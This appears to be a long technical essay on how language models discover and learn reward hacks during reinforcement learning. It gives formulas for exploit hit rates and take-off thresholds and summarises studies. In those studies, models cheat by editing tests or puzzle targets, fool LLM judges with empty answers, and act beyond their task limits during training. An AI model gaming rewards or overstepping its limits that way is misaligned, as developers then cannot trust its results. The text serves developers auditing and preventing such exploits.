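*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from reality. With J for the expected total reward, this means that for some policies π and π′,

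J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

A model that omits a profitable billing fault fits this definition, because it ranks resubmitting below ordinary work when resubmitting actually earns more. A model can therefore hide a real exploit by leaving something out, or suggest one that doesn't exist by making a false prediction.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. If a small change to the policy raises the predicted reward but lowers the real one, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. To rule this out, predicted and real reward would have to increase in the same direction from every policy, and the paper proves that the two rankings would then be identical. So a reversal exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly, the model rates them all equal, or every policy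 really earns the same reward. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

Many reversals are too small to matter, and the paper gives a planning horizon within which large ones are impossible. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

h = ½ · [(1 + x) + √((1 − x)² + 4x/e)]

Here e is the model's largest error in the probability of any single-step outcome, and x is the largest reversal the user will tolerate, meaning that no two policies can differ by more than x in reality and by more than x in the opposite direction in the model. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps.

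For x = 1 and an error of 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 per cent extends it to 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. These are worst-case figures, and real reversals may be much smaller. The theorems also assume that the agent observes the full state, but the print-shop program does not observe all of it.

When an agent trains entirely inside a learned model, training can keep strengthening an exploit that doesn't exist. Acting in the real shop would let the agent discover that the predicted payoff does not arrive and correct its model.

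An imaginary exploit can also lead to a real one. If a planner wrongly expects a payoff after five resubmissions, and the first four trigger the double count, it will trigger the real fault while trying to reach the imaginary one. Optimistic planners, which seek out uncertain actions, are more likely to do this. Pessimistic planners, which treat poorly understood actions as if they led to bad outcomes, would probably try neither sequence.

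## Pretrained knowledge and exploits in language-model training

A language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge that the print-shop program lacked in most of the earlier examples. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes programs and their tests, server manuals, bug reports, and complaints from customers who were charged twice. To predict such text well, the model has to learn how test files, servers and automatic graders usually work.

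GRPO is still model-free when it trains such a policy, but the policy's pretrained knowledge affects what it tries. Suppose an exploit requires a specific 20-token command. A network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 writes it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A language model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 writes it about once in 87 attempts.

Pretraining can make a model trigger an exploit more often even if the model does not represent why the exploit works. One print-shop model might resubmit a job to see what happens because it was trained on text saying that billing systems sometimes count a repeated request twice. Another might do so only because the scripts in its training data often retry an operation when no confirmation arrives. The second model does not represent any link between resubmission and reward, but it can still trigger the double count.

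### Hit rates before training on the task

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) measured how often language models use exploits in games without training on those games. They added a mock file system to text games such as Wordle and planted exploits in it, so that software could detect every use. In single-player games, a model could read a file containing the answer or exploit a bug. In two-player games, it could read or alter its opponent's instructions.

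Twelve models played 21 games, with five sequences of three rounds per game. They used an exploit in 17.2 per cent of sequences, averaged over the four kinds of exploit, with rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. If each training attempt had a 17.2 per cent chance of using the exploit, 95 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain it at least once, so there would be no long wait for a first success.

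The rates also depended on the exploit. Models used the bugs in 34.8 per cent of sequences on average, but altered the opponent's instructions in only 3.8 per cent. A low rate for one exploit is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another. In a separate test of five models, most used exploits more often as the games became harder. Exploits are therefore easier to learn on hard tasks, both because models try them more often and because honest attempts earn less, which makes the exploit's reward stand out more. Telling the models not to exploit the game reduced the rate, but not to zero.

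Roth and colleagues also had models play ten rounds of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier rounds. Three of the five models found the planted answer, often only after several rounds, and then almost always used an exploit again. Their parameters did not change during play, so a language model can discover and repeat an exploit within one long attempt, before reinforcement learning has strengthened that behavior.

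All of these exploits were in files that the models could open. The results are weaker evidence about a billing fault that leaves no trace on the screen, although a model might still guess that such a fault exists.

In the key-and-hammer game, the hit rate closely followed the pretraining data. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote the corpus using a scripted player that switched to the hammer after two failures with probability 57 per cent. The pretrained models did so with probability 56 per cent. When the corpus showed the switch less often, the models tried it about as rarely.

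Some rules appeared in only 900 of the 9 million games, but reinforcement learning improved the models' play on those rules too. The models had seen about 900,000 examples of the general skill of switching, mostly on other rules. Searching a pretraining corpus for one particular exploit could therefore greatly underestimate how well the corpus prepares a model to find it.

### The coverage coefficient

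Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that poor coverage can make learning expensive however cleverly the learner explores. In their setting, a model receives a prompt x, writes a response y, and earns a reward between 0 and R_max. The learner starts from a base policy π_ref and tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

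KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the base policy, and β sets the penalty for moving. If π* is the best policy by this standard, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any response:

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Foster and colleagues describe the coefficient C as roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base policy to get a high reward by chance, so a high C means poor coverage.

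Suppose the base policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(1/β). With β = 0.05, it uses the exploit almost every time, so C is about 10,000, or 1/p. With β = 0.2, it uses the exploit only about 1.5 per cent of the time, and C is about 146. The stronger penalty lowers C by making the exploit less worthwhile, but the base policy still takes 10,000 attempts on average to find it.

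The lower bound concerns the number of responses the learner has to generate, which Foster and colleagues use as their measure of computation. In the worst case, this number is at least on the order of

min{C, e^(R_max/β)}

The second term appears because C can never exceed it. The theorem also requires the policy to have enough adjustable features, and it does not apply to a learner that checks the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses.

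The proof uses a problem with one high-reward response that the base policy rarely produces. The learner can adjust its parameters and sample again, but the response stays unlikely unless the parameters already point almost exactly towards it, and the number of directions to search grows exponentially with the number of features, d. Alternatively, the learner can sample from the base policy until the response appears, which takes about C draws.

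### Why active exploration saves only some of the cost

The number of responses a learner generates and the number of rewards it needs are separate measures of efficiency. A passive learner, which samples from its current policy and scores every response, needs on the order of C rewards in the worst case. A learner that explores actively can come within ε of the best policy with about d²/ε² rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if coverage is very poor.

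In its first phase, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws pairs of responses from the base policy and compares their features. It queries their rewards only if they differ in a way that earlier queries have not covered, and otherwise discards the pair. With d features, there is a limited number of new ways to differ, so the number of reward queries stays small however many pairs the algorithm draws. It still has to generate the discarded pairs, whose number grows with C.

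In the print shop, generating a response could mean drafting a day's schedule, and checking its reward could mean running the shop for a day. If one draft in 10,000 produces the double count, a program that runs every schedule it drafts would take 27 years on average to find it. A program that drafts 100,000 schedules in an evening and runs only the most unusual ones might find it within months. Active exploration therefore weakens any protection that comes from rewards being slow or expensive to obtain, but it does not reduce the number of drafts needed to produce the exploit.

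This saving depends on the features. The theorems cover linear softmax policies, in which a weighted sum of d features adjusts the base policy's score for each response. They assume that some choice of weights gives the best policy. If the features describe only paper sizes and deadlines, they may not distinguish the profitable order of resubmissions from an unprofitable one, which would leave the program with no basis for picking the right draft.

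Adding an exploration bonus to the training objective is also not enough. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to linear softmax policies can always use both rewards and computation efficiently, even when coverage is good. SpannerSampling avoids this limit through extra sampling and filtering each time it produces a response.

Under stronger assumptions, the learner can explore one token at a time, and how much it must explore depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. If a command has 20 tokens and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.01, the coverage coefficient is about 10⁴⁰ for the whole command but about 100 for each token.

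### When pretrained habits narrow the search

Pretraining can also make a behaviour less likely than random choice would. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, a 2026 paper, shows this with a game called ColorButton. A model chooses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again, so there are only 18 possible sequences. One sequence earns a reward, and the model gets no feedback until the end.

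Before training, the model mostly chose green-blue-red and red-blue-green. When the rewarded sequence was green-blue-red, the model succeeded 60 per cent of the time at the start and 100 per cent after eight GRPO updates with groups of 16. When the rewarded sequence was red-red-green, no group of 256 contained a success, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates. A policy choosing uniformly would miss the sequence in a group of 256 only about once in two million groups. The formula p = qᵏ can therefore give a probability that is too low or too high if q comes from counting the available actions. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) presents the two runs only as an illustration, since they differ in both the sequence and the group size.

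A model that remembers its failures can avoid this problem by ruling out each failed sequence, so it would need at most 18 attempts. The same paper tested this on eight software-repair tasks selected to show the contrast. The model failed all ten times when it started afresh, but succeeded within two to six attempts when it kept its history and edits between attempts. A print-shop agent that can read its own records of schedules and income could likewise search for the billing fault more systematically than GRPO's independent attempts would.

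Ordinary benchmarks show a similar limit on what GRPO discovers. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that GRPO made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but that the trained model's advantage over the starting model shrank as both got more attempts. The paper concludes that GRPO raises the probability of correct solutions the model already samples, but does not find new ones. This limit is less strict when training includes related tasks, as with the model that learned to solve ten-branch graphs after training on smaller ones.

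The grid puzzles with hidden scores, from the 2017 collection AI Safety Gridworlds, show the effect of narrow exploration when the exploit is easy to reach. In one puzzle, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut across a marked square lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao tested four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model before reinforcement learning. All scored close to the minimum, without the gap between visible reward and hidden score that appeared later.

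After training, the largest model earned a visible reward of about 40 on Absent Supervisor but a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, the two larger models reached a visible reward of about 22 by moving back and forth, while their hidden score was near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50, but the models never sampled that strategy. Reinforcement learning produced the gap, so the fact that the models did not exploit the reward before training did not mean the exploit would be hard to find.

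Finer credit assignment could not help, because no attempt contained the intended strategy. The small group size of four attempts may have made the problem worse, because a strategy used in 1 per cent of attempts appears in only about 4 per cent of groups that size.

Clearer instructions can also make a model produce the intended behaviour more often, so that it competes more with an exploit. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models what the puzzles were for. When they told a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

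### Supplying the exploit before training

*Countdown-Code* tests what happens when a model sees a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. Training rewards the model if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether it solved the original puzzle, so they can count cheating exactly.

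Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at the actual puzzles.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model that had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice but does not remove successful cheats. About 1.2 per cent of the remaining solutions, or fewer than 200, involved cheating.

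After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but as with the robot-sorting puzzles, training amplified a rate close to zero. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most began to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and more than 96 per cent in the final evaluation. But Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent.

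The fine-tuning examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's examples, nearly always cheated by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Prior knowledge can therefore determine both whether training finds an exploit and which one it finds.

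A follow-up experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fine-tuning set of 2,000. Models took longer to start exploiting the test with 5 per cent cheating examples than with 10 or 20 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B ended at about 80 per cent cheating in all three cases, so its resistance at 1.2 per cent did not mean it was unable to learn the exploit. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19 per cent cheating with 5 per cent cheating examples, compared with about 61 per cent in the earlier experiment without fine-tuning. The honest examples may have made real solutions easier to find, although the two experiments are not exactly comparable.

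Researchers can also supply knowledge in documents instead of worked examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. The documents described reward hacking (exploiting a reward) as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar framing in prompts in 2025. These synthetic documents were meant to change the model's attitude to exploits, but documents could also describe the exploits themselves.

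If researchers supply an exploit before training, the model first succeeds with it much sooner. The experiment can then measure how quickly reward spreads the exploit and what other behaviour changes with it, but not how often a model without that knowledge would have found the exploit. Such experiments can still be realistic, since real training data may contain the same knowledge by accident, as o4-mini's solutions did.

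### When exploitation becomes dominant

In their SimHack experiments, Deng and colleagues found that an exploit's starting hit rate is not enough to predict when it will take over. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the task. They tested 33 training recipes that varied the model, problem order, learning rate and number of attempts per problem.

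Their simulator suggests why the starting rate is not enough. For each problem, it tracks a number z, which measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of an exploit against answers that are neither correct nor exploitative. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes z to

z′ = (1 + ηA) · z + η · b

where η is the learning rate. The values of A and b depend on what the model tried, and how well it scored, on all the problems in the batch. A strengthens or weakens the shift that has already happened on a problem. Through b, success with an exploit on one problem can raise exploitation on another where the model has never tried it. The simulator tracks correct answers in the same way, and they compete with exploits for probability.

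Two models with the same average starting rate can therefore develop differently, because one might exploit problems that have little influence on the rest while the other exploits a few that lead it to exploit many more. Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how strongly exploiting them encouraged the exploitation of other problems. The examples they show from the top three are obvious shortcuts, such as writing in the expected answers, and these were not the most common failures. Chance also matters, since repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different times.

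The simulator's median error of 11.3 per cent comes from eight recipes it had not seen, each with ten real runs. It ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs did not reach onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

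The simulator was barely better than the five real runs at predicting early onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. Early onset is the more useful figure for a developer who wants to stop training before exploitation takes over.

A developer could not use this method for an exploit that nobody knows about, because fitting the simulator requires earlier runs in which software has labelled each exploit. Deng and colleagues also estimated starting rates from 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem and replaced zeros with a small positive number. For an exploit with a true rate of one in a million, the prediction would depend heavily on that assumed number.

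### More attempts per problem

Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem can make onset earlier, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made take-off less likely in the key-and-hammer game. Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems at 16 per step, so raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 raised the total from 256 to 1,024 per step. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues instead kept the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups.

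The results seem to conflict because the experiments differ in the expected number of successful groups, the quantity that predicted take-off in the key-and-hammer game. The table's values are calculated assuming that every problem has the same hit rate p.

| Hit rate and group size | Successful groups per step of 16 problems | Successful groups per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001, groups of 16 | 0.25 | 9.9 |
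| p = 0.001, groups of 64 | 0.99 | 9.7 |
| p = 0.05, groups of 16 | 9.0 | 350 |
| p = 0.05, groups of 64 | 15.4 | 150 |

Larger groups give more successful groups per step at both hit rates, which fits the earlier onset. When the exploit is very rare, group size hardly changes the number of successful groups per attempt, because even a group of 64 seldom contains more than one success. At a hit rate of 5 per cent, many successes fall in the same group, so the larger groups produce fewer than half as many successful groups from the same number of attempts.

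The key-and-hammer game resembles the second case, because the hammer's successes were concentrated on the few problems with a changed lock.

Deng and colleagues measured onset in training steps. If the number of problems per step stays the same, groups of 64 make four times as many attempts per step as groups of 16, so they would need fewer attempts overall only if they reached onset in less than a quarter as many steps. In that case, a developer who increases the group size should therefore expect an exploit to appear at an earlier step, but not necessarily after fewer attempts.

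### Outside actions during training

Two developers have reported that language-model agents took actions outside the assigned task during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, reports that the agent repeatedly acted outside its intended limits, although the prompts had not requested these actions and the tasks did not require them. The paper links this behaviour to reinforcement learning but does not show that reward reinforced it. The incidents recurred with no clear pattern over time, whereas a behaviour that training reinforces should generally become more common. Before reinforcement learning, ROME had trained on about 300 billion tokens of synthetic data that included other models' use of tools, so it may already have had some tendency to act this way.

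The evidence for reinforcement is stronger in the second case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe beyond the limits of the task became more common during a training run that contributed to an internal research model. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour, and that this may have contributed to the model's later misconduct in evaluations. The rising rate alone could have other causes, such as greater persistence on hard tasks.

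That statement rests on OpenAI's own analysis. Redwood Research (2026) investigated the later incident with the evaluation group METR, but their inquiry did not cover the earlier events in training. If OpenAI is right, the behaviour met both the sampling condition and the credit condition in a real training run.

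## Estimating when an exploit is too rare or too long to learn

An exploit that an agent never finds in one training run can become habitual in a longer one, so calling an exploit "unlearnable" means little without stating the training budget. An exploit is practically unlearnable if its chance of take-off is below a stated level, for a stated starting policy, training algorithm and budget. The starting policy determines the hit rate p, the algorithm affects how many successes take-off requires, and the budget limits the number of attempts. This section uses a level of 10 per cent, though a developer worried about a very harmful exploit might choose 1 per cent.

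The estimate below applies only to exploits whose payoff arrives within the credited period.

### A worked estimate

The following figures are an illustration. Suppose a run has 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, the exploit is possible on every problem, and 35 successful groups give even odds of take-off, as in the key-and-hammer game. Then 0.35 per cent of groups have to contain a success. A group of 16 contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, so the starting hit rate has to be

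p = 1 − (1 − 0.0035)^(1/16) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 4,600. Since p = qᵏ for an exploit of k steps, the longest exploit with at least even odds has ln p / ln q steps, rounded down.

| | Even odds | Even odds, 100 times the budget | Even odds, noisy reward | 10 per cent odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 160,000 | 16 million | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Successes needed | 35 groups | 35 groups | 400 attempts | 10 groups |
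| Hit rate needed | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Longest exploit, q = 0.02 (uniform choice among 50 actions) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Longest exploit, q = 0.1 | 3 steps | 5 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| Longest exploit, q = 0.5 | 12 steps | 18 steps | 8 steps | 13 steps |
| Longest exploit, q = 0.9 | 79 steps | 123 steps | 56 steps | 91 steps |

The noisy case uses the earlier example in which a learner needs 400 exploit attempts to distinguish an extra reward of 1 from ordinary variation of 10. Based on the last column, an exploit is practically unlearnable in this run if it takes at least 3 steps at q = 0.02, 5 at q = 0.1, 14 at q = 0.5 or 92 at q = 0.9.

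The boundary is quite sharp because each extra step multiplies p by q. At q = 0.5, the take-off formula gives an 11-step exploit about a 90 per cent chance of take-off, compared with 55 per cent for 12 steps, 24 per cent for 13 and 9 per cent for 14.

The maximum length depends far more on q than on the budget. A hundredfold increase in the budget adds only two steps at q = 0.1 and six at q = 0.5. At q = 0.99, an exploit of 838 steps would have even odds on the original budget.

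Length therefore gives little protection when the policy is already likely to take most of an exploit's steps. Suppose the print-shop program starts an exploit in only one attempt in 1,000, but then takes each further step with probability 0.99. It completes a 100-step exploit about once in 2,700 attempts, so take-off is more likely than not.

### Published training budgets

Many recent language-model runs are larger than the illustration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, for 10,400 steps with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or 5.3 million attempts in total. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. At their default of 768 attempts per step, this would be 5.7 million attempts, but the run used larger batches.

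Runs on agent tasks can have fewer attempts because each attempt is much longer. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives about 25,000 attempts per step and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. Its timeline covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, or roughly $3.50 per attempt.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of tool use, reports 640,000 attempts. At the low end, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots on 2,304 attempts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192. At that size, training would use up the illustrative budget in at most 20 steps.

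The next table applies the 35-group threshold to these budgets, although the runs used different models and algorithms.

| Run | Attempts | Hit rate for even odds | Longest exploit, q = 0.1 | Longest exploit, q = 0.5 | Longest exploit, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 2,304 | 1 in 63 | 1 step | 5 steps | 39 steps |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 4 steps | 14 steps | 93 steps |
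| *MiMo-V2.6* | about 750,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 4 steps | 14 steps | 94 steps |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 5.3 million | 1 in 150,000 | 5 steps | 17 steps | 113 steps |
| Khatri and colleagues | at least 5.7 million | 1 in 160,000 | 5 steps | 17 steps | 113 steps |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about 2,300 times as many attempts as the robot planner, but at q = 0.5 this extends the limit only from 5 steps to 17.

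These figures overstate the number of attempts at an exploit that is possible on only some tasks. For example, cybersecurity made up 4 per cent of the tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, so an exploit possible only on those tasks would have about 30,000 attempts. That lowers the limit at q = 0.5 from 14 steps to 9.

Filtering gives the agent more chances to find a rare exploit. Xiaomi's training discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and sampled others to replace them. The filter keeps a group with one successful exploit among failures. The relevant budget is therefore the number of groups sampled, which is larger than the number used for training.

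### A threshold from a larger model

The figure of 35 comes from small models. For comparison, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a second language model's judgments as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

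For each pattern of this kind, the researchers calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = attempts per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the starting hit rate. The untrained policy produced the 14 patterns the researchers studied only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They then ran 300 training steps of 256 attempts each, or 76,800 attempts in all. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of the test answers that were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

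The model learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The first pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. A pattern that the judge accepts nearly every time can therefore remain unexploited if the policy seldom produces it.

The number of training steps before exploitation began was close to inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards. Each successful pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. Replacing 35 with this range means the illustrative run needs a hit rate of 0.0015 to 0.005, and the longest learnable exploit at q = 0.5 falls from 12 steps to between 7 and 9. The comparison is rough because Lyu and colleagues counted rewards actually received, whereas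 35 is the number of successful groups expected at the starting hit rate.

The policy that had not seen the patterns in fine-tuning did not learn to exploit any of them in 300 steps. If all 19 of its natural cases had been the same pattern and the judge had always accepted it, the policy would have needed about 2.2 million attempts to collect 234 rewards at that rate. This is 28 times as many attempts as these runs allowed, but less than half the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

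The number of successes needed to learn an exploit also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Exploitation began only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easier problems, the model never learned patterns with exposures of up to 9.4, or about 2,800 expected rewards over a run. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent on easy ones. GRPO therefore gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much credit on the hard problems. A threshold measured on hard tasks is likely to overstate the risk on easy ones.

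One exploit can also help the agent learn another. In six other runs, the researchers put only two patterns into the fine-tuning data. In three of these, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and eventually replaced it. Its starting exposure was 0.89 to 1.46, although no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 had taken hold in the main runs. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often has an advantage over it.

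Blocking the most likely exploit does not delay exploitation much either. When the researchers made the judge reject the pattern that had dominated a run, another became dominant only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. An estimate for one exploit can therefore greatly understate the risk from a task with many. If a task has 100 exploits, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being learned, the chance that the agent learns at least one is 63 per cent.

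### How the assumptions change the estimate

**Independent steps.** The estimate raises the average q to the power k. If q varies between situations, the result is too low, because most successes come from a few favourable situations. Suppose the print-shop program's q averages 0.1, but is 0.9 on one day in ten and about 0.01 on the rest. For a five-step exploit, the estimate is one success in 100,000 attempts, but the actual rate is about one in 17.

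Successes can also cluster within an attempt, as when the models tested by Roth and colleagues kept exploiting a game after doing so once. The error reverses if the policy avoids repeating an action that had no visible effect, because a run of four resubmissions is then rarer than q⁴.

The formula also assumes that the whole exploit must occur in a single attempt. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method without this requirement. It joins fragments from separate attempts, then replays the combined sequence to check that it works. With 12 steps at q = 0.5, each six-step half occurs about once in 64 attempts, while the full sequence occurs about once in 4,096. To use this method in the print shop, the program would have to know which fragments to join.

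The estimate treats the hit rate, p, as constant. The threshold of 35 uses the starting hit rate, so it already allows for the changes in p typical of the key-and-hammer game. If p rises faster than that, the exploit is easier to learn than the estimate suggests. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the first pattern to take hold collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting rate. In the runs with two patterns, the figure was 2.1 to 3.4 times, and exploitation began after 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted number of steps.

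A faster fall in p lowers the limit on exploit length. If p halves every 1,000 attempts, the illustrative run needs a starting hit rate of about 0.027 to expect 35 successful groups. At q = 0.5, the limit is five steps instead of 12.

**The estimate assumes no partial reward.** With partial rewards, the limit applies only to the longest stretch without one, so the estimate is too low. Suppose an exploit gives some reward halfway through, and the learner masters the first half before starting on the second. If it spends half of the 10,000 groups on each part, it could learn 11 steps per part at q = 0.5, or 22 in total.

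An exploit can also get early reward by occurring alongside good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by planting biases in a judge. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and began later for biases less closely associated with genuine success.

Related training can raise p well above what the individual steps suggest, so an estimate that assumes no transfer can be too low. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five mathematical problems in which each problem uses the previous answer. Reinforcement learning improved performance substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the models could already solve the separate parts.

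*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar gap on tasks that apply four text transformations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent, even with twice the token budget. After a supervised warm-up on combined transformations, accuracy was 40 to 48 per cent before any reinforcement learning. Someone estimating p should therefore check the training data for shorter versions of the exploit as well as its separate steps.

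The threshold of 35 successes comes from small models. The right number for a large commercial model could be higher or lower, but the limit in steps is not very sensitive to it. Doubling the threshold shortens the limit by about one step at q = 0.5 and by between six and seven at q = 0.9. A tenfold error changes the limit by only one step at q = 0.1.

### What clean samples can prove

Before training, a developer can sample the starting policy many times and look for exploits. If each sample has probability p of containing an exploit, the chance that n independent samples contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, so finding no exploits in n samples gives 95 per cent confidence that p is below that value.

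With 10,000 clean samples, the upper bound on the hit rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The illustrative run has an even chance of take-off at a hit rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so this audit does not rule out take-off. If the hit rate equalled the bound, the run would produce about 48 successful groups on average and have a 66 per cent chance of take-off.

The number of samples an audit needs grows with the training budget. When p is small, a run of N attempts produces about Np successful groups on average. Keeping this below 10, and the chance of take-off below about 10 per cent, requires p to be less than 10/N. An audit with n clean samples can establish this only if 3/n is below 10/N, so n has to be at least 0.3N. That is 48,000 samples for the illustrative run and 1.6 million for one as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

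For Lyu and colleagues, 4,000 samples, about 5 per cent of a run, were enough because their exploits needed several hundred rewards. An exposure of 1.92 in a batch of 256 means a hit rate of 0.0075, so a pattern that common would appear at least 30 times in 4,000 samples on average. But an exploit at the illustrative threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ would have a 42 per cent chance of not appearing in those samples.

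A developer who already knows what the exploit looks like can estimate p with fewer samples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues dealt with actions whose probabilities were as low as one in 100,000, which ordinary sampling would almost never have produced. They read the probability of the rare action directly from the model at each decision and sampled only the rest of the attempt. A developer can also place the model partway through an exploit and measure how often it takes the next step. For an exploit with 12 steps at q = 0.5, a hundred samples per step, or 1,200 in total, would give a fair estimate of p, whereas 1,200 full attempts would most likely contain no exploit.

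This does not work for an exploit nobody has thought of, and ordinary sampling may miss it too. A person reading the print-shop program's schedules would see some odd resubmissions but still mark the sample as clean. Comparing the number of jobs billed with the number printed would reveal the double count, even to someone who didn't know about the fault. But the test would have to include the real billing system, because a copy without the fault would produce clean samples however often the program resubmitted jobs.

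The samples also have to match the tasks used in training. If an exploit is possible on only 1 per cent of tasks, 10,000 samples spread evenly over all tasks include about 100 relevant ones. Finding no exploit in those 100 shows only that the hit rate on the relevant tasks is below about 3 per cent.

If sampling finds no exploit, that result applies only to the policy that produced the samples. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked models during training and tested them on a fixed set of answers that earned the measured reward but failed the real task. Some versions exploited the reward less than 5 per cent of the time but scored high on this test, and their predicted exploitation rate 20 steps later was 37 per cent. The predicted rate was 25 per cent for versions that already exploited the reward 15 to 30 per cent of the time but scored low. A developer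 who relies on sampling would therefore have to repeat it during training, often enough to catch such a rise.
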